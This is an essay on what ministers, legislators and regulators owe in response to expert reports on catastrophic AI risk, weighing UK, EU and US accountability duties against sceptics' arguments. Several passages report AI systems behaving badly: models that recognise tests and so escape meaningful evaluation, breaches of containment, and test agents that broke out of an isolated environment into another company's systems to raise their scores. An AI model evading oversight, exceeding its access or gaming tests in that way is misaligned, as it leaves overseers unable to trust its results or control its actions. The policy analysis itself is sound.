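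How many governments asked for the report is less clear than the phrase "mandate by world leaders" in Bengio's foreword might suggest. The Declaration does not mention the report, and British ministers announced it. Nominating someone to the advisory panel is better evidence that another government wanted the report, and 29 countries did so for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Which officials have notice

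The clearest case of an official put on notice is a minister for AI in one of those 29 countries whose government also joined at Bletchley. The expectation comes with the post, so it applies even if she took office in 2025 and had nothing to do with the summit. Her department should hold the papers, and she can fairly ask for a few weeks to read them.

The public can require more of a chief scientific adviser. Ministers rely on her to tell them which warnings deserve their time, so she ought to know how the writers reached their findings, where they disagree, and whether her own government has described the findings accurately. Australia's nominee to the panel was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, and its industry department has published a short summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The summary gives cyberattacks as an example of malicious use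 and misleading information as an example of a malfunction, but it mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. An Australian official who relied on it would not have learned that experts her government had helped to choose were discussing those two risks, although the government as a whole had every opportunity to know.

Ordinary legislators have a weaker connection to the documents. In Britain, ministers described the Declaration and the planned scientific report in a statement to Parliament, so members had notice that both existed. That is probably enough for a member who works on farming or transport, who may leave the detail to colleagues on the relevant committee, much as voters leave it to ministers. She needs to know more if she joins that committee or votes on a bill to regulate AI, because she is then exercising the power that the reports were meant to inform. Legislators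 also have to check on ministers, and committee members cannot tell whether a minister has read the report if they haven't read it themselves.

It would be odd to require a town's head of housing to know about loss of control. She has a duty to residents to know a good deal about any AI system that ranks applicants for homes, but the Declaration and the reports give her no work on extinction. A local emergency planner is a harder case. She has to prepare for disease outbreaks and cyberattacks on hospitals, two fields the governments at Bletchley singled out. But she can prepare for both without reading about AI, and national officials are responsible for telling her if AI has made either more likely.

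Most of the UN's 193 member states had nobody at Bletchley. Officials from these states can say that their governments agreed to nothing there, and many could once have added that nobody had consulted or informed them. That second claim became less plausible in July 2026. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, had set up the UN panel, and Guterres told the Geneva meeting that "every country has a seat at the table" for the first time, according to the UN text of his speech. Ressa said the panel avoided recommending policies partly so that the report would be usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

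Even so, the public can expect less of an official in a small ministry with no AI companies to supervise than of her counterparts in Washington or Beijing. The Declaration names only developers as having a "particularly strong responsibility", but Ó hÉigeartaigh read the phrase as also covering "the governments of countries that house them". His reading is sensible, because those governments can do the most with the information.

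The case of the absent state also exposes a weakness in the view. If agreeing and asking increase what the public may require of officials, a government can reduce those requirements by staying away from summits and nominating nobody. A defender of the view can reply that officials have a duty to look out for hazards because of their office, whether or not their government takes part. That is a good reply, but it makes the view depend less on the documents and more on the first premise and on whatever evidence a careful official would have found anyway.

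### What officials can say in their defence

The Declaration's promises are not legally binding, so a minister may answer that nobody can hold her to them. But the argument from notice uses the Declaration to show what governments had heard and accepted, and a text does not have to be enforceable to show that. A stronger reply is that governments joined for many reasons. Rashik Parmar, who then headed the British computing body BCS, welcomed the Declaration for its attention to present problems such as disinformation, which he called "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". A government that might have signed for the same reason would still have known that the passage on catastrophic harm was there, but its signature would be little evidence of how seriously it took that passage.

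Ministers might also defend themselves by citing the disclaimers, which say that the Safety Reports do not represent the views of the governments that supported them. On this view, a minister does not have to endorse the contents, but she still has to know them. Company directors are likewise expected to have read the auditor's report, though they do not write it and may think it mistaken, and much of its value to them comes from its independence. At the UN launch, Bengio said that the panel's work "would become very politicized" if it made recommendations, and that its job was to see that decisions were well informed.

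The disclaimers weaken some of the supporters' claims. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the realities that the panel describes "impossible to set aside", referring to the uneven spread of AI's benefits. Even on that subject, a minister who has studied a finding may have good reasons to reject it. Ressa described the UN report as "the minimum we all agree on", but its text allows members not to endorse every point. An official can be required to know only that the panel reported a finding and what qualifications its members attached.

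Officials could also complain that they receive more reports than they can read. In July 2026 alone, they received the UN panel's report, the new Singapore Consensus, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and a statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned about the economic effects of advanced AI. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), a law firm's note on that statement, adds a papal encyclical and a 38-page essay to the list. The 2026 Safety Report runs to 220 pages, and its team had already issued an interim update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

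This complaint is stronger for a legislator with two or three staff than for a minister, whose department exists partly to read things for her. A department can decide for itself what to do with an open letter, but it has no such excuse for ignoring a study that its own government requested. The executive summary of the 2026 edition takes up about three pages and the section on loss of control about eight, so a minister could read both in an hour. If she then never raised the subject again, a critic who relied on notice alone would have no further complaint against her.

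## The view that officials must examine the claims and answer them, but need not accept them

On a more demanding view, a minister must engage with expert documents as well as read them, and give the public an answer with reasons. The documents determine which questions she must be able to answer, but not what her answers should be. A minister who agreed with every page of a report but never explained what she would do about it would not have met this duty.

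Goldberg's conditions do not cover answering in public, so that duty needs a separate argument. *Science-based policymaking* (Kurtulmus 2026) provides one for scientific advice in general, drawing mainly on the British response to COVID-19. Faik Kurtulmus, a philosopher at Sabancı University in Istanbul, argues that a government that uses scientific advice is democratically accountable only if (1) the government, not its scientists, makes policy, (2) it takes the relevant considerations into account in the light of good evidence, and (3) the public can judge its choices against the evidence it had at the time. If the government "messes up when it should have known better", he writes, people should be able to see this and hold it to account.

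Voters cannot make that judgement if they know only the outcome. Kurtulmus argues that when voters lack the government's evidence, governments tend to favour policies whose benefits are easy to see. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case because voters see nothing until the disaster happens, so neglecting precautions looks like saving money. If a minister has to give her reasons in advance, voters can judge them before a disaster happens.

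### Why this suits reports without recommendations

The International AI Safety Reports and the UN panel's report recommend no policies, so a minister has no advice to follow or refuse. They also offer no single expert opinion on loss of control for her to adopt. But their findings raise questions for her, such as whether she thinks AI systems could develop the capabilities they would need to escape control, whether she expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and who in her department would hear about it first. She can be sceptical or alarmed in her answers.

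The view also suits the division of labour intended in these reports. Kurtulmus describes temptations for both scientists and governments. Scientists who expect a government to choose badly may leave things out to steer it, and a government that wants to avoid blame may claim that it is only following the science. During the pandemic, some British advisers began to fear that ministers were shifting accountability for hard decisions onto them. A minister who must give her own reasons for her decisions on AI can hardly claim that the scientists decided for her.

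However, Kurtulmus warns that a government can keep awkward matters out of sight by controlling what it asks its advisers. The UN General Assembly confined its AI panel to civilian matters, so a minister could answer every question the panel's report raises without mentioning autonomous weapons. Kurtulmus suggests letting opposition parties put questions to advisers, and having advisers who disagree publish dissenting opinions, as US Supreme Court justices do. A signed dissent on loss of control of AI would give the minister, and anyone questioning her, a specific argument to address.

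### Britain's duty to explain

Some governments have already accepted duties of this kind, though not with the AI reports in mind. The British government drafted its rules after a quarrel over drugs policy, in which it dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and leading scientists protested, according to the British Ecological Society, in *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*.

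Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), ministers should publicly explain the reasons for their policy decisions, particularly when a decision is not consistent with scientific advice, and represent the evidence accurately. They should not prejudge advice or reject it before it is published. A minister who is inclined not to accept the advice of a Scientific Advisory Committee should normally meet its chair before making a final decision. The Principles set no penalty for breaking these rules, but complaints go to the department's chief scientific adviser and, in serious cases, to the government's chief scientific adviser.

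Ministers can reject advisers' recommendations or their reading of the evidence, and people at the time treated the two differently. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, in *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009), wrote that ministers had the right to decide policy but should publish their reasons if they rejected a committee's recommendation. A House of Commons committee wanted a stricter rule for evidence. According to the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*, the MPs thought the government should reject an expert committee's assessment of the evidence only in "exceptional circumstances" and should give the chair its reasons in writing.

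The government left the stricter rule out of its Principles, but the rule matters here because the AI reports consist almost entirely of assessments of evidence. Their assessment of loss of control is that experts disagree about how likely and how severe it would be, so a minister can accept that assessment completely and remain a sceptic.

It is debatable whether the Principles apply to the AI reports. They cover advisory committees and "other independent scientific and engineering advice to government". The 2026 Report is independent, the British government announced the series, and a British institute has helped to run its secretariat. But the Report is meant for policymakers in many countries, and its advisory panel is not a British Scientific Advisory Committee, so the minister probably need not meet Bengio before disagreeing with him.

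The general duty to explain decisions applies no matter who gave the advice. The government restated this duty in its *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, which it updated in July 2026. A department that never made a decision about loss of control might claim it had nothing to explain. Kurtulmus would not accept this if the department had alternatives to consider, because he counts keeping an existing policy as a choice.

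### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act gives a panel of independent experts a formal way to warn officials. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 members in June 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Bengio is a member.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which depends mainly on how capable the model is. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

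The European Commission set the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding information from the company, evaluating the model and requesting safety measures. If it decides not to use them, it closes the alert.

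The regulation requires the panel to justify its alerts and the Office to examine them within a deadline, but it does not require the Office to answer the experts or explain why it closed an alert. The Office must, however, give reasons when it refuses to seek information from a company on the panel's behalf, or when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help.

An alert must also concern a particular model. The panel could not send one merely because the 2026 Report says that people might lose control of AI, though it could cite the report's evidence in an alert about a specific model. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, mentions no alerts.

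It described something close to what the engagement view recommends. After a special meeting in October about incidents in which companies lost control of models, expert members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not dictate what the Office should conclude. The Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

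### The American duty to answer comments

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a proposal and invites public comments. Courts long treated an agency's failure to answer important comments as a sign that its rule was arbitrary. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the Yale Law Journal, the Supreme Court first described answering as a procedural duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, where it held that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The duty rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, but *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that no provision of the Act states it exactly. The duty developed mostly in the lower courts.

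An agency may reject a comment, but its reply has to address the point. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered the agency's single plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifted across state borders. Commenters had questioned whether the plan's measures would still make sense if some states dropped out. The agency pointed to a provision that kept the plan in force however many states remained. The Court decided that this "side-stepped" the concern, since it did not show that the measures would still be cost-effective with far fewer states. The Court also rejected the agency's defence that nobody had raised that exact objection, because the agency's own statements showed that it had understood the problem.

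The American duty has the most force of the three, because a court can suspend a rule if the agency fails to meet the duty. It also has the least direct connection to the AI documents. If an agency proposed safety rules for advanced AI, anyone could submit the 2026 Report's section on loss of control as a comment, and the agency would have to answer its significant points. But the duty arises only when an agency proposes a rule, so it burdens officials who want to act on the risk more than officials who ignore it.

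### How a minister can judge experts she cannot follow

A minister who has to assess claims about AI will rarely be able to check the science herself. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, set out criteria for deciding whom to believe in that situation. She wrote them for citizens with a secondary education and access to the web, and tested them on climate change.

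Anderson first ranks people by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers active in the field, then those whose work other experts rely on, and finally the field's leaders. In her view, the weight their testimony deserves rises especially steeply over the last three groups. She then considers honesty, and counts conflicts of interest, earlier scientific misconduct, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents against a witness.

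She also asks whether experts hold themselves accountable to other experts, which she calls epistemic responsibility. They should submit work to peer review, share their data and respond to criticism. She calls it "dialogic irrationality" to keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to them. In her example, a person who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists the fossil ancestors of modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A bystander who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

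Finally, she asks whether trustworthy experts agree, which laypeople can learn from literature reviews, surveys of experts, and reports by leading scientific bodies. She thinks laypeople should suspend judgement until these experts agree, and then accept their conclusion even if a handful of scientists dissent.

The 2026 Report does well on some of these criteria. Bengio is at the top of Anderson's scale in machine learning, but whether people could lose control of AI also depends on how companies and governments behave, and he has no comparable standing there. In judging honesty, the minister should note that companies selling AI commented on a draft. Their interest could lead them to play down a danger or to advertise how powerful their products are, although the writers were free to ignore their comments. The writers set out the sceptics' reasons and sent drafts to outside specialists,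 which is good evidence of responsibility.

Experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, so Anderson's advice would be to suspend judgement on both points. That would not allow the minister to dismiss the report, because she has good reason to trust its writers when they tell her the question is open. But Anderson's advice concerns what to believe, and a minister, unlike a citizen, must also decide what the government does in the meantime, when waiting means choosing to leave things as they are.

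### A reply to Parliament

Suppose that in November 2026 a member of Parliament asks the minister for AI what assessment she has made of the 2026 Report's section on loss of control. Her office drafts a reply saying that the government takes AI safety extremely seriously and is working closely with international partners. Someone who had never opened the Report could have written that, so the reply is no evidence that anyone has examined the section.

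To do better, the minister has to separate the claims. The Report describes sceptics who argue that AI systems may never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Report's finding that models increasingly recognise tests weakens the second argument. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, observers learn less from the result. A minister who wants to side with the sceptics therefore needs to rely on their first argument, or explain why monitoring a model in use would succeed where testing it before release had failed.

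She also has to take account of what has happened since the Report appeared in February. The member will want to know whether the breaches of containment that the EU is asking about have changed her view. She can reasonably say that they have not, because a model that escapes a test environment until engineers stop it falls far short of a lasting loss of control. But she has to give that answer, and the member can then ask how quickly the engineers noticed.

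She might reply that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and that she has not settled on a probability. She has asked the AI Security Institute and two researchers who find the idea implausible to assess the evidence, and has published their assessments. She accepts that tests have become less reliable, so she no longer relies on companies' results alone. She will not propose a law this year, because she believes she can get the information she needs without one, but she will reconsider if a company refuses to provide it.

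A more worried minister could give the same account of the evidence and then announce a bill, and both ministers would have met the duty. A minister who told Parliament that the Report proved AI would escape human control would fail it, because she would have misrepresented the evidence. The British Principles forbid such misrepresentation whichever side it helps.

### Two replies from Brussels

After the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI in August 2026, people asked whether the rules were enough to protect Europeans from AI agents going rogue. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said, "You can feel safe at home in Europe". His reason was that the EU had put safeguards in place. This is a poor reply because the people asking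 already knew about the safeguards and doubted that they would work.

Regnier gave a much better answer to four members of the European Parliament, who had argued that the rules did not apply while companies were still researching, testing or developing a model. He said the Commission can enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if it loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, including through cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. This directly contradicts the members' claim about the law, so a lawyer can check who is right. The members can also press him on the loss-of-control condition, which seems to mean that the Commission must wait until something has gone wrong. Regnier did not address staffing, which worried one of the four, Brando Benifei. The AI Office has only about 125 staff.

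Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a middling reply in August. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks. She said the Act requires companies to assess risks continuously and maintain safety mechanisms. She took a clear position and gave a reason for it, but her reason relies on companies' assessments, and she did not mention the evidence that models can recognise tests.

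The EU's heads of government have started to engage with the claims, but have done less than either official. At an informal meeting in Dublin, they heard from Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, they will return to AI on 5 February 2027. The duty to engage allows officials time to think, and setting a date makes it easier to notice if they never answer.

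### Whether a reasoned reply can be an empty formality

A department can write a specific, well-organised reply that nobody there believes, and the minister can read it out without having thought about the subject. Anderson's criteria would not detect this. She points out that the evolution denier in her example could have answered the palaeontologist by claiming that two of the fossil whales were reptiles. The claim is false, but it has the form of a rational reply, and a bystander could not fault him for ignoring the argument.

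American experience gives the objection some support. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, says that agencies take comments seriously, especially when they contain new data, but that a final rule rarely differs drastically from the proposal. It discusses the duty to respond under the heading "Protecting the Agency", and says that industry and large environmental organisations are the ones able to challenge rules effectively in court. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to write its replies for the judge. The small changes suggest that officials can usually answer their critics and keep the policy they wanted, though they do not prove that the replies are empty, since an agency has usually done much of its analysis before it publishes a proposal.

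Even an insincere reply has some value, because, unlike silence, it commits the official to something that other people can check. Any zoologist can refute the claim that the whales were reptiles. Judges likewise did not have to settle the science of ozone to see that the environmental agency had missed the point.

That defence depends on somebody following up the first answer. Kurtulmus says that no individual citizen can go through a government's evidence and decide whether it did a good job, and that the press, opposition parties and parliamentary committees have to help. No court will review a minister's answer to a question about AI, and the member who asked may have no time to pursue it. With little effort, a parliamentary committee could send her answer to Bengio and to one of the sceptics who advised him, and ask each whether she had described their views correctly.

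## The view that disputed expert opinion creates no special expectation

If ministers must answer serious warnings in public, somebody has to decide which warnings are serious. Sceptics about catastrophic risk from AI think that open letters and summits have been a bad way to decide. They think experts disagree so much about this risk that the public has no right to expect anything special of officials, who should treat warnings about it like any other contested prediction.

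The modest version of this view is that officials need not believe the catastrophic-risk claim or act as though it were true. The bold version is that they need not even look into it. Most sceptics who write about policy defend only the modest version, and some want officials to study the subject more than they do now.

### Why extinction probabilities may be worthless

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast to them. Someone offering odds on a horse race has no such obligation. Their example of such a limit is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would disadvantage the people and firms that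 benefit from open models in order to guard against a speculative danger.

An insurer can explain her estimate of a driver's risk with records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Nobody has a reference class for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help either, because people are worried about later systems. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the figure would describe only today's systems.

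Scientists can estimate the risk of some rare disasters from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can infer how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

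Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that a minister might simply trust the forecasters with the best records. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for an event whose chance is one in a million.

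Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule that many forecasting contests use, their average scores differ by something on the order of 0.01 on those events, and so by about 0.0001 over all events. Luck makes scores vary far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. It would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster was better, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for her whole career and still have an excellent record.

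Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does best to report a figure near the top of her range.

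These errors matter because officials may multiply the probabilities by the stakes. Among about 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody has a method for deciding which figure a minister should use, even though the larger one might seem to justify stopping AI development. Counting all the people who might ever be born makes the loss so large that almost any probability makes extinction the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

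### What an official may conclude from bad numbers

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know that. They argue that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, so an estimate that might be too low needs less scrutiny. This is a reasonable principle about coercion, but it does not reduce the risk.

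Other critics defend the forecasts or offer substitutes for them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that published probabilities let people see who has been consistently accurate about AI progress. That works for events in the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting such milestones, but it does not work for extinction. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, but says policymakers can use other tools for handling uncertainty without asking experts for probabilities.

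So a minister can fairly refuse to believe any particular figure, or to license or ban AI models on the basis of one. But the argument is about justifying limits on other people's freedom, and reading about loss of control does not limit anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments should not "do nothing". They want policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible, and policymaking that responds better to new evidence. Englander adds that such policies should also be useful if the risk turns out to be high, which seems right too.

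### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's long essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also explains why they expect people to keep control of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They see AI as a tool whose effects will take decades to unfold, because organisations adopt tools slowly, and they think people can stay in charge of it without drastic laws.

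"AI as Normal Technology" discusses a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. It responds with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The paper argues that systems have to prove themselves in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail long before it had much power. It treats deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's internals, and can use AI to help detect it.

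Later events weaken this argument somewhat. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found a flaw in an internal service, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for material that would raise their test scores. Nobody had trusted these agents with access to another company's computers, so the usual practice of giving AI minor tasks before major ones did not prevent the break-in. A defender of the argument could plausibly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure that engineers can fix, and the harm was far from catastrophic. But the case for calm now depends more on containing AI systems than on adopting them slowly.

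*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Its author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway.

Their most useful contribution to the question of what officials owe is their definition of a "speculative" risk, which is one that may really be zero and that further observation or research could show to be zero or not. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, in this category. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the matter. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because no such measurements could show whether the war is coming.

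If the danger from AI resembles the asteroid, officials have good reason to investigate, since doing so could settle whether the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They say governments should not leave reducing uncertainty to experts, but should pay for research into how criminals actually use AI, monitor failures, encourage joint studies by researchers who disagree, and be ready to change course. But they also predict that evidence is unlikely to resolve the experts' differences in worldview. If so, ministers cannot wait for the experts to agree, though they can still learn whether particular assumptions hold.

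Their position had not hardened by 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan called the existential threats that technologists predict "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them.

### Signatures, expertise and money

Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" because it does not pretend to be precise. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that counting experts is a poor substitute for weighing evidence, because all of them are subject to the same biases. Yet after Meta's head of AI warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the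 industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

A signature is good evidence of what the signatory believes, which is mainly what the Center for AI Safety set out to show with its one-sentence statement. It is evidence that the belief is true only to the extent that the signatory knows something readers don't, and readers can't tell whether she does from a sentence that gives no reasons. References in an open letter can also mislead an official who assumes that every cited researcher supports it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported in March 2023 that four experts were concerned to find their work cited in a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

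This objection applies only weakly to the International AI Safety Reports, because they give evidence and the sceptics' reasons. It is a reason to prefer the reports to open letters.

Many signatories build AI systems, and critics doubt that this qualifies them to predict what those systems will do to the world. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed the builders knew best. It quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage, with critics ignored or labelled sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor add that specialists have done worse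 in past studies than people trained in forecasting.

The same doubt applies to the critics, since a linguist or psychologist has no proven skill at forecasting AI either. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, claims that the psychologist Steven Pinker has thought further gains in AI's intelligence implausible at each stage since about 2019, and has been wrong each time. Alexander is not impartial, since he says he means to impugn Pinker's honour, but Pinker's predictions are public and anyone can check them.

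Engineers who build AI models know some things that outsiders do not, such as whether a model recently escaped its test environment and how long the escape went unnoticed. An official can reasonably rely on them for such facts while discounting their views about the future of civilisation.

Engineers who work for AI companies also have a financial interest in what officials believe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by saying that more research was needed. AI executives, he argues, exaggerate a future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only they can control the technology. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not observe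 one themselves. He thinks it more likely that executives kept telling the story because they saw it working than that they conspired, and he cites no internal document showing a plan.

People easily become suspicious of dire warnings that come with only modest proposals. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for warning of civilisational catastrophe while proposing little more than transparency laws as a start.

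But some people who warn about AI have asked for measures that would cost them money. The Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement by staff of the main Western AI companies asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Google and OpenAI. A company that wanted only to sell more AI would hardly ask for this. A cynic can say that a slowdown binding everyone would hurt the leading companies least, since their rivals would have to stop catching up. The requests are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the 2023 signature, but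 not proof.

The financial explanation also fails for some of the most prominent signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Both sides have commercial interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies. A minister who discounts testimony from people with a financial stake has to discount those companies' testimony too, which gives her more need for tests that no company controls. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the 2026 Safety Report found that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test for and monitor emerging risks.

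### Harms that have already happened

Many critics of the extinction warnings care less about whether the warnings are true than about which issues they displace. Kayser-Bril says that before 2023, "AI risks" in official American and European documents meant proven ones, such as discrimination. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement. According to Kayser-Bril, she praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

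The timing is suggestive, but a politician under pressure from industry might have weakened the Act without hearing about extinction. The expert reports provide a little more evidence. Computer Weekly noted that the 2025 Safety Report discussed discrimination in more detail than the 2026 edition, which mentions it only briefly. But the 2026 edition also covers lost jobs, inequality and the weakening of people's skills. It cites a study in which clinicians became worse at spotting tumours without AI after three months of using it.

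In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument without accusing anyone of bad faith. They say that if AI is a normal technology, bias, job losses, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. They also warn that precautions can conflict. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the concentration of power.

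Their argument does not justify doing nothing about either kind of harm. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the argument does not extend to laws against harms from existing AI, such as deepfakes. Some measures also address both kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government will help no matter what AI turns out to be.

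The displacement argument is strongest when it is about how officials divide their time and money. In that form, it supports giving catastrophic risk a modest share. It would support ignoring catastrophic risk only if the few hours officials spend reading about it would otherwise have made a real difference to victims of discrimination or deepfakes.

### Von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning

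The European Commission has already been criticised for trusting a forecast too readily. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, von der Leyen said that people had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request for her sources. The sources were statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei and Altman had both signed the extinction statement.

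On 10 November the Council published a letter from 73 scientists to von der Leyen (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The letter calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (opening reprinted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The scientists added that repeating such claims without independent checks damaged Europe's reputation as a reliable source of knowledge.

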